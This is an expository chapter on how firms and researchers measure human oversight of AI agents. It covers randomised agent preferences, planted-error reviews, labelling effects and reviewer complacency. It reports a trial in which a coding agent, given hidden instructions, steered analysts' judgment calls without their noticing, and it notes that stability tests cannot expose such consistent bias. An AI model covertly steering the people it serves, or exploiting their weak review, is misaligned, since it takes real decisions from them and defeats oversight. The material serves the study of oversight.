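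Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, a ten-minute check costs €8 and finds half of the agent's mistakes, and the manager can redo the work for €20 with a 70% chance of success. If €4,000 is at stake for the firm, the check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × (2,800 − 20) − 8, or €270. If a mistake is only as bad for the manager as losing €100, the same check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × (70 − 20) − 8, or −€3, and the manager skips it. If the agent were right 95% of the time, the check would still be worth about €60 to the firm, but the manager would have even less reason to do it.

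## Decisions with several defensible answers

The warehouse received ten pumps instead of twelve. An auditor can establish that the firm should pay for ten, but not what the manager should do about the missing two. The firm could wait for them, which keeps the supplier happy, or cancel them and buy elsewhere, which may be quicker. Sensible managers would disagree, and the outcome won't show which choice was better, because nobody learns how the other would have turned out.

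Over-reliance, RAIR, RSR and d′ can't be measured for decisions with several defensible answers, because they all compare decisions with a right answer. The switch fraction and the weight of advice don't need a right answer, but they do need the manager's initial judgment, and the manager may not have formed one before the recommendation arrives.

### Randomising what the agent favours

Suppose the firm has 100 short deliveries where waiting and cancelling are both acceptable. The agent recommends cancelling every time, and the manager cancels 80 orders. Agreement is 80%, but a manager who dislikes unreliable suppliers might have cancelled the same 80 without any advice.

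Researchers can find out by tossing a coin for each delivery to decide which option the agent will favour. Say it favours cancelling in 50 cases, and the manager cancels 40 of those orders. It favours waiting in the other 50, and the manager cancels 15. The effect of the recommendation is

share cancelled when the agent favours cancelling − share cancelled when it favours waiting

which is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points. The coin ensures that the two groups of deliveries differ only by chance in every other respect. With 100 deliveries, chance still leaves a 95% range of about 33 to 67 points. If the manager never rejects an option just because the agent favours it, an effect of 50 points means that the recommendation settled half of the decisions. The manager's own preferences settled the rest.

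The manager followed the agent in 75% of the 100 cases (40 + 35). When the two groups are the same size, the follow rate equals 50% plus half the effect, so a manager who ignored the agent would still match its recommendation in half the cases. The follow rate should therefore be compared with 50%, not zero.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption by randomising the preferences of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative.

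The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it, and would be satisfied with a rise in farm productivity of about 3–4%. The board hadn't said how to measure productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices before they could produce an estimate. The follow rates in the table come from a Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

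| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes before and after joining | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | The whole membership | 81% |

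A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth toss set its preference on the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes the hidden instructions. The agent had to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about any of this, and none guessed.

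Across the four choices, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The effect was 72 percentage points, with a 95% range of 60 to 83.

KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so most of that 86% does not come from people changing their minds. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The analyst had already expressed a preference in only 38 cases. Those analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave way in a single line when the agent argued against two parts of it. The 60% is based on only about twenty decisions, but the gap between 60% and 6% is too wide to be due to chance.

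The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate this effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, and put that effect at 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one final recommendation, so these tests are weak. For the first effect, a rough calculation from the two percentages gives a range of about −9 to 45 points, which is consistent with no effect or a large one.

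Analysts may have had little left to decide by the time they reached the recommendation, because they already had an estimate and the board had told them what size of effect it wanted. The agent's four randomly assigned preferences on the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and excluded analysts who recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial. Still, it suggests that a board that scrutinised only the recommendation would miss the earlier choices that shaped it.

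### Why the analysts' own accounts missed it

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to explain each choice without looking back at the conversation. Most correctly remembered what they had chosen. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Of the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

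The evidence does not support press reports that presented this as a kind of mind control. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason without saying where it came from, just as people rarely credit the colleague who first suggested an idea. The 15% therefore shows how often analysts mentioned the agent's role without being asked about it, and others might have acknowledged it if asked directly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

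The result rules out written justifications and confidence ratings as simple ways to detect the agent's influence. Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reaches the same conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

Counting mistakes would not reveal the agent's influence either. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 worked without the agent, and six of them made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work alone, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 11 people are too few for a reliable error rate. But the comparison shows how a firm could see fewer errors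 and faster work, and miss entirely that the agent was settling most of the judgment calls.

### One agent, many approvals

Several features of the trial probably made the agent's influence stronger than it would be in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to take a side, and the researchers attributed its influence to "making the case for only one option". The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. An accounts manager who has dealt with a pump supplier for ten years has more knowledge to judge a recommendation with. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and nothing real depended on the answer. Separately, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which is later than good practice requires.

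IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

The study also didn't compare the AI with a human colleague. A confident colleague who spoke first might have moved the analysts just as far. KIberblick likens the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal presented, which psychologists described long before LLMs.

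Unlike colleagues, copies of one agent may all have the same preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without any assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-way decisions allow 32 combinations, so random choices would produce any particular one about 3% of the time. Ordinary agents evidently have preferences, though they may argue for them less forcefully than the trial's agent did.

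Sharing an agent can make managers agree more often, which matters to any firm that treats several approvals as independent opinions. Suppose three managers each decide whether to wait for missing goods, and without advice each is equally likely to choose either option. All three would agree 25% of the time. If they use the same agent, it always recommends waiting, and each independently follows it 86% of the time, all three would agree 64% of the time. Someone who saw three matching approvals would reasonably take them as strong support for waiting, even though most of the agreement came from the agent's recommendation.

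A second agent may not help, because two different agents can make the same choices. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents analysed a social-science question that many human teams had already tackled. Both agents included national income per person as a control in all their models, while fewer than one in ten of the human models did. The human teams also made 32 modelling decisions that neither agent made in any run, though each agent had only 20 runs, so some rare choices may be missing by chance.

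In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), however, AI agents analysed the same data independently and produced different estimates. Most of the variation came from a few methodological choices, and sometimes a single choice accounted for nearly all of it. Agents that made the same choice carried it out in much the same way. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, much of the variation disappeared. A firm that wants independent opinions from several agents or managers should therefore collect them all before sharing any.

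### Rating quality without a right answer

Randomising which option the agent prefers shows how much it influences managers' decisions, but not whether those decisions are good. To judge quality, researchers usually use blind expert rating, in which experts who don't know which decisions involved AI score each one independently against written criteria.

The criteria need care when there are several defensible answers. An expert who would have cancelled the pumps may mark down every decision to wait. It is better to ask whether the manager considered the facts that mattered, such as how soon the factory needs the pumps and whether anyone else sells them. Researchers then check whether the experts agree more than chance would produce. Suppose two purchasing experts each rate 50 decisions as good or poor, each calls 70% of them good, and they agree on 40. Two people rating at random in those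 proportions would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses how much of the remaining room they covered:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.52, the experts share a standard to some extent, but one expert's score for one decision means little, so the researchers should average scores from several experts.

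Blinded experts can still be impressed by good writing. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders gave wrong recommendations higher marks when the consultant had used AI. One remedy is to replace the original prose with a standard form that lists only the facts the manager consulted and the option chosen.

Camuffo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used expert ratings in an experiment with 976 managers recruited online. Each manager learned a framework for thinking about strategy, then developed and revised a theory of how a business could create value. In a third of the design, managers had no AI. Another group used GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window, and the rest used Aristotle, an agentic system the researchers built around the same framework, with specialised assistants for different parts of the reasoning. The experiment tested a reduced version of Aristotle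 with three of its ten assistants.

Both kinds of AI made managers more confident and more optimistic about their theories. The ordinary chatbot also modestly but reliably improved the theories' expert-rated quality on average. The agentic system produced no average gain, but its effects varied between managers. Experienced managers produced better theories with it and did not become overconfident. Highly educated managers, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better theories, which the researchers call a possible "expertise trap".

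For a firm choosing a system, the average result, which favours the plain chatbot, is more reliable than the subgroup results. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the managers' experience or education, and people with long experience differ from people with doctorates in many other ways. The subgroups are also smaller than the full sample, so their results are more likely to be flukes. The method is still useful for spotting misplaced confidence when no right answer exists. Nobody can say that 80% confidence in a strategy is too high, but if an AI system raises confidence without changing blind ratings, the extra confidence has no visible basis.

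The benefit that Camuffo and colleagues found for experienced managers seems to conflict with the cooperative trial, where experience offered no reliable protection, but the two experiments measured different things. An experienced manager may follow an agent as often as a novice does and still benefit more. Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a hint of how in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which twenty professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often sacrificed completion to break the task down and examine the output. The sample is too small to establish how common this is. The test also had invalid answers for experts to find, whereas the same scrutiny would find nothing wrong with either of two defensible options.

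Another possible standard is the decision-maker's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* gave each participant three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas, all based on the participant's answers about what they valued. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave the reasons the participant would give. The second matched only the recommendation, and the third only the reasons. A firm could similarly write down its priorities, such as keeping small suppliers solvent, and check whether the agent's recommendations and reasons fit them.

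### How far a recommendation holds

A manager deciding about one order has no randomised trial or panel of experts to consult. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing the recommendation itself. They define its epistemic warrant, a term adapted from philosophers' accounts of knowledge, as the range of circumstances in which it remains supported. Warrant can't be observed directly, so they estimate it from whether the model's preference survives four tiers of tests, T0 to T3. The pump examples here are invented.

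| Test | What changes | Example for the missing pumps | Category if the preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model gets the same question repeatedly | Ask ten times whether to wait or cancel | No Warrant |
| T1 | The presentation, but not the decision | Put "cancel" before "wait" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The case becomes more specific | The factory needs the pumps within a week | Conditional Warrant |
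| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | The missing goods are valves | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has Strong Warrant. Recommendations in the lower categories can also be useful. Suppose the agent recommends waiting but would switch to cancelling if the factory needed the pumps within a week. The manager then knows to check how soon the factory needs them before approving, which a stated confidence of 85% would not have shown.

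Vardi and Sedoc tested the scheme on choices between two options and had another LLM write the variations. Independent raters agreed with the intended tier for 23 of 24 sampled variations. On 40 questions that experts had sorted by warrant in advance, the average category rose or stayed level as the experts' category rose for all six models, and the upward trend was statistically reliable for five. On a separate set of 100 questions, people who answered independently tended to agree more when the warrant was stronger. This pattern appeared for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six, and difficulty did not explain it.

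These results show that the categories track something, though not necessarily the quality of the advice. People and models can agree on a conventional but poor answer, and Vardi and Sedoc accept that nobody can check the categories directly against true warrant. They also don't define "reasonable", so whoever chooses the variations strongly influences the category. If the firm tests only mild variations, nearly everything will look strongly supported.

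The cooperative trial suggests a harder case, in which an agent has a hidden instruction to favour yield per hectare. The agent would probably favour yield consistently when asked ten times, and also when the options were reversed. It would then pass T0 and T1 and earn at least Conditional Warrant, even though its preference was set by a coin toss. The tests can expose an unstable preference, but they cannot distinguish consistent bias from consistent support.

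### Influence without error

Following a defensible suggestion is often not a problem when each decision is considered on its own. If waiting and cancelling are equally good, the firm loses nothing when the agent picks, and the manager saves the effort of choosing. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms may be right to spend the time elsewhere. The 86% follow rate should therefore not be read as an 86% failure rate.

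Defensible choices add up. Each of the four in the cooperative's case could shift the estimate by several points, while the board's threshold was 3–4%. An agent that always favoured the more generous option could push the estimate for a doubtful programme above the threshold, and a reviewer who checked each step would find nothing to correct. Similarly, a manager who always waits for missing goods on an agent's advice has adopted a lenient policy towards suppliers that nobody in the firm decided on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps formal authority while real authority passes to the agent. A coin toss settled the choice in the trial, but in an office it depends on whatever produced the agent's default preferences. Every department with the same agent gets the same defaults, so the policy can spread through the whole firm.

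*Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that an approval record can't show whether this has happened, and proposes that people write down the alternatives and their own reasons before accepting a recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first, or make the best case for each option. None of these procedures has yet been shown to work for such decisions, and the analysts who stated a preference first and then abandoned it are a reason for caution. A firm could test a procedure by randomising which option the agent prefers, under both the old procedure and the new one, and checking whether the 72-point effect is smaller under the new one.

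When the choices are few and each is easy to carry out, the firm doesn't have to pick one analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes having agents list every defensible analysis, run them all and report how the conclusion varies. The cooperative's four choices make 16 combinations. If the gain is above 4% in 14 of them, the board can roll out the service whichever one the agent prefers. If it is above 4% in only eight, the board knows that the decision depends on the definition of productivity, which the board should settle.

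A firm can't both wait for a late delivery and cancel it to compare the results, but it can set a rule in advance. The rule might be that managers wait up to two weeks for suppliers with a good record and otherwise cancel. A recommendation to wait three weeks would then be wrong, and the firm could count how often managers accept such recommendations.

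## Finding planted errors in an agent's work

Rejecting an invoice is a yes-or-no decision about one recommendation. But agents also draft budgets, contracts and reports, and a manager who reviews a draft may catch some of its mistakes and miss others. Researchers test this by planting errors in the draft, so they know what the manager should find.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose researchers plant ten errors in a budget that an agent drafted. The manager flags eight items, five of which contain planted errors.

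precision = planted errors flagged / all flags = 5/8 = 0.625

recall = planted errors flagged / all planted errors = 5/10 = 0.5

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56

Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of flags that were justified. F1 is an average of the two that falls closer to the lower one. A manager who correctly flags one of ten planted errors, and flags nothing else, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The F1 is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

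These measures suit documents better than d′ does. Calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, which depends on how many correct items the document contains. In a budget, that number changes depending on whether an item is a row, a figure or a sentence. Precision requires counting only the flags.

Careless checking can raise F1, though. The invoice manager rejected 20 recommendations, nine of which were wrong, for a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.225 and an F1 of 0.30. A manager who rejected all 200 unread would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and a higher F1 of 0.33. F1 is also the same, 0.67, for someone who flags only five of ten errors and someone who flags all ten along with ten correct items. The first result is worse if missed errors are expensive, and the second is worse if each flag takes an hour of somebody's time. A study that reports F1 should also report precision and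 recall.

Managers may also have good reason to flag something that the researchers didn't plant. They may have found a real mistake that the researchers didn't know about, or asked a sensible question about an odd figure. Someone who knows the subject should review these flags before the researchers count them as false alarms.

### The same drafts under three labels

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test whether managers check an AI's work differently when their firm calls it an employee. The paper's example of an AI employee is an imaginary accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a manager must approve any payment.

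The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, each containing planted errors. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. Managers in the same field received the same documents but were randomly assigned one of three introductions. One said that the manager had used an AI tool to write the documents. Another said that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, and the third said that they came from Alex, a human employee who also reported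 to the manager.

The versions differed in more than the label. The finance managers' introduction said they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The tool version also made the manager, in a sense, the author of the drafts, while the other two made the manager a supervisor. Any difference in checking could come from the word "employee", the six months, or reviewing someone else's work instead of one's own.

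On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Average F1 was 0.48 for the AI tool, and the estimates for the other two labels were within 0.005 of that. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's drafts caught 41% of the errors, and 70% of their flags were correct. These figures leave out about 100 managers who submitted no reviewed documents. F1 also excludes managers who flagged nothing, whose behavior most resembles rubber-stamping.

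### Managers whose firms list AI agents

The label did seem to matter to managers who said in the survey that their firms list AI agents on a chart. The table shows this subgroup's average under the "AI tool" label and how much the other labels changed it.

| Outcome in the subgroup | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
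| Recall | 0.37 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Asked for another review at a possible cost | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |

With the "AI employee" label, these managers also assigned 8 percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI system, up from 19%. Their precision and recall both fell, which looks more like poorer reading than greater reluctance to flag errors. A manager who only became more reluctant would catch fewer errors but would usually still flag the most obvious ones, so precision would rise. These managers caught fewer errors, and a larger share of their flags were mistaken.

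In Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result by comparing the AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet assume they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve did. On this account, the managers checked less because the work no longer felt like theirs, not because they thought the AI was good. The experiment gives this some support, since the label did not significantly change how confident managers felt about signing off.

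Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the comparison between labels is fair within the subgroup of managers whose firms put agents on their charts. But the experiment can't show that adding an agent to the chart would make a firm's managers less careful, because the researchers didn't randomly assign firms to add one. Firms that do so are larger, and the managers from them were more often middle managers than directors or executives. The pattern did not reappear when the researchers divided managers by daily AI use, company size, or whether they worked in technology, but they report no such check for seniority.

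The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 belonged to it, it had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. The charts in the draft show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and make the effects look more certain. The published standard errors are enough to calculate rough 95% intervals for how much the effect of the "AI employee" label differed between managers with agents on the org chart and managers without.

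| Outcome | Difference between the two groups | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −8 points | −16 to −1 |
| Asked for another review at a possible cost | +25 points | +8 to +42 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −10 points | −20 to 0 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +7 points | −1 to +14 |

The evidence is strongest for the extra requests for review. The drop in F1 could be anywhere from trivial to twice the estimate, and the shift in responsibility may be due to chance.

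Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find one with an effect, so it matters whether they chose this one in advance. The public registration of the trial, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists error detection, escalation and confidence among the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, says that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one that the researchers had registered. The result is best treated as a promising hypothesis that needs a new sample. (The registration also puts the experiment in January 2026, whereas the draft has January 2025, presumably a slip.)

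Accounts of the experiment don't agree on the size of the drop. The preliminary draft from March 2026 gives 16%, which is the fall in F1 as a share of 0.44, although its abstract calls this a reduction in "error catching". Recall, which measures the share of errors caught, fell by 19%. Dunham reports 16% from the version of 1 July, and Heil reports 17% fewer errors from the version available in late November, when it was still a working paper. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes the 16% as a fall in "monitoring intensity", which F1 doesn't measure either.

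BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the consulting firm's notice of a *Harvard Business Review* article by three of the researchers and a colleague, gives the highest headline figure. It says that managers "identified 18% fewer errors", which is close to the fall in recall and may come from it. The gap between 16% and 18% hardly matters, but the notice attributes the effect to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. A reader would conclude that calling an AI an employee makes managers in general less careful, but the experiment found no such effect across all managers.

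### Paying managers to admit a poor review

Escalation is hard to measure in an experiment because participants give up nothing by asking for help. Wiles and colleagues first asked managers whether they would like someone else to review the documents too. About 98% said yes, which shows only that people accept help when it has no downside for them.

They then asked again with a stake. A manager who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. A manager who declined kept the tickets they had. If p is the manager's own estimate of the chance that they caught fewer than half, the expected gain from asking is

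3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.5. So it pays to ask for another review if, and only if, one's own review was probably poor. With this rule, requests fell to about 45%.

Someone who knew the rule beforehand could skip the reading, ask for another review and be certain of three tickets. Wiles and colleagues avoided this by explaining the rule only after the review. If a firm used it every month, managers would know the rule after the first month, and the firm would be rewarding them for skipping the reading.

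Wiles and colleagues also counted how often managers asked for another review after doing poorly or declined one after doing well. With the AI tool, managers made the choice that matched their performance about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so they evidently had only a vague idea of how well they had done. Average recall was 41%, so most managers had probably caught fewer than half of the errors, and many who declined another review would have benefited from one.

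By this measure, the "AI employee" label improved the fit between managers' choices and their performance by about 17 points in the subgroup. Managers did worse and asked for more help, and the rule paid them to ask when they had done badly. Heil reports that the researchers call the extra requests a "hot potato" effect, as if managers were passing the problem on to avoid being left with it. The managers may equally have known that they had read carelessly. But the better fit doesn't prove that they had become better at judging their own reviews. When most reviews are poor, anyone who asks for help more often will be right more often, whether or not they can tell a good review from a bad one.

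Nor can the experiment show whether the documents would have ended up worse, because nobody carried out the extra reviews. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever the first one missed. With the AI tool, the first reviewer catches 37% of the errors and half of the managers ask for a second review, so the two stages together catch

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.49

With the "AI employee", the first reviewer catches only 30%, but 72% ask for a second review, and the total is

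0.30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 0.70 = 0.49

The 22 additional second reviews for every 100 managers would almost exactly make up for the weaker checking. In practice they would probably make up for less of it, because errors that one manager overlooks are often hard for the next one to spot too, and a second reviewer who knows that someone has already checked the document may read it less closely. A firm should therefore measure the errors that remain after the last review.

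### Errors that no single decision reveals

A careful reader could have found every error in those budgets and job descriptions. Bias is harder to find, because recommending either of two equally qualified candidates is defensible. Only a series of such recommendations can show that an agent favors white applicants.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington planted this kind of error in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated LLM that favoured some racial groups to varying degrees. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time, whichever group they favoured. The equal rates without AI make this finding more convincing, because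 they show that participants were not already inclined to choose that way. But the participants were not recruiters filling real jobs, and they had little reason to suspect the system or to compare its recommendations with one another.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals instead. About 1,400 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some had a system that discriminated and others had one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so the experiment found no sign that overseers could tell a discriminatory system from a fair one.

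In interviews, however, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed a bias and seen no reason to act on it. Training people to spot discrimination would help only those who had missed it. To tell the two groups apart, a study should record reviewers' decisions and ask them whether they think the recommendations favour anyone.

### Better AI, less effort

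A reviewer can also stop checking because checking rarely turns up an error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people put in less effort as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to a worse result when a person is involved. The reasoning is similar to that of Aghion and Tirole's model.

Dell'Acqua then tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 CVs. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the job was in software engineering, and the recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three systems: a "Perfect" AI that was about 99% accurate, a "Good" one that was 85% accurate or a "Bad" one that was 75% accurate. Each recruiter knew which kind they had. The task had a right answer. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's explanation that recruiters had to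 judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills.

Recruiters with the "Bad" AI outperformed those with the "Good" AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Mollick reports that recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with no AI.

This doesn't mean that a firm should buy the worse system, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend it. The experiment compares two groups of recruiters, and either group might have done worse than if everyone had accepted all of the 85% AI's recommendations. The recruiters were also told how good their AI was, so it's hard to know whether they stayed alert because of the mistakes they came across or just because of the warning. If the warning was enough, a firm could keep the better AI and tell managers where it fails.

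### Why rare errors slip through

Over 44 recommendations, the "Bad" AI would make about 11 mistakes, the "Good" one six or seven, and the "Perfect" one usually none. Recruiters with a better AI therefore had fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

In visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff examine luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This is partly because people who keep finding nothing give up sooner on each image.

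People also demand more evidence before they call something an error when errors are rarer, which can be sensible. The best threshold for rejecting a recommendation rises with the ratio of right recommendations to wrong ones. That ratio is 4 for the invoices, but it would be 49 if only four of the 200 recommendations were wrong. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a reviewer should then need evidence about twelve times as strong before rejecting one.

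The table shows how this affects a reviewer who is much better than the invoice manager at telling errors from correct work, with a d′ of 2 instead of 0.73. The reviewer keeps the threshold suited to frequent errors in the middle row and switches to the one for rare errors in the bottom row.

| Batch of 200 | Errors caught | False flags | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 errors | 24.8 | 7.2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
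| 4 errors, old threshold | 2.5 | 8.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 errors, new threshold | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Raising the threshold reduces total mistakes from about ten to fewer than four, but the reviewer then catches only one error in six. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold is lower again, which brings recall back up to 58%. A firm that wants its managers to keep catching rare errors therefore has to make sure they know how serious a missed error is and hold them accountable for it.

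In the middle row, most of the flags are false even though the reviewer's behaviour hasn't changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example of the same arithmetic. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only 7% of the women it flags have cancer. Even physicians often guess far too high. A finance director who sees that four flags in five were unfounded might likewise misjudge a vigilant manager and tell them to raise fewer flags.

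### What many planted errors do to a study

Most experiments on AI advice include far more errors than a working agent would make. In the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews that participants saw, and every document in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues contained errors. Researchers have good reason to do this, because rarer errors require more recommendations. Giving reviewers 100 chances to catch an error takes 500 recommendations if one in five is wrong, but 5,000 if one in fifty is.

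Planting errors more often than the agent makes them may lead reviewers to check more carefully than they do at work, because someone who finds two mistakes on the first page expects more and keeps looking. For the reviewer in the table, a study with 40 errors in 200 would find a recall of 62%. A firm whose agent makes four errors in 200 might then rely on that reviewer, whose recall at the lower error rate is only 17%.

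Laboratory studies also have features that push recall down. The managers in the organisation-chart experiment had about four minutes for each document, knew nothing about the business behind it, and lost little by missing an error. Nobody knows whether they would catch more or less than 41% in their own jobs. Comparisons within a study are safer because every group sees the same errors, but even these may not carry over to the workplace. For example, a label that lowers recall from 37% to 30% when errors are common can't lower it by seven points if managers catch only 5% to begin with.

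F1 scores are not comparable between studies with different numbers of errors. The top two rows of the table describe the same reviewer with the same threshold, but F1 drops from 0.69 to 0.32 because there are fewer errors to find. A vendor could roughly double its review screen's F1 score by testing it on drafts with more errors.

One remedy is to give some reviewers a batch in which 20% of the recommendations are wrong, others 10%, and a larger group 2%. Researchers could then measure how quickly recall falls as errors become rarer. The 2% group needs to be larger because each reviewer in it sees so few errors. A reviewer with four errors to find can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which is an imprecise measure of one person's recall, but the average over a hundred reviewers is informative.

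The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of an AI. When too many dengue cases in its training data biased the AI towards that diagnosis, participants became worse at judging when to rely on it. The sample was small and the participants were not doctors, but real agents' errors also follow patterns. A manager who learns that the invoice agent often makes mistakes on invoices for delivered goods can concentrate on those. If researchers spread planted errors evenly over all the invoices, there is no pattern to learn, and the study will underestimate a manager who would have learned one.

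## Reviewing an agent's plans, logs and requests for approval

The invoice agent made its mistake with the twelve pumps when it skipped the delivery record. It then compared the figures, wrote a justification and filled in the form without further mistakes, all before the manager saw the recommendation. The manager therefore had to find one bad step among several correct ones.

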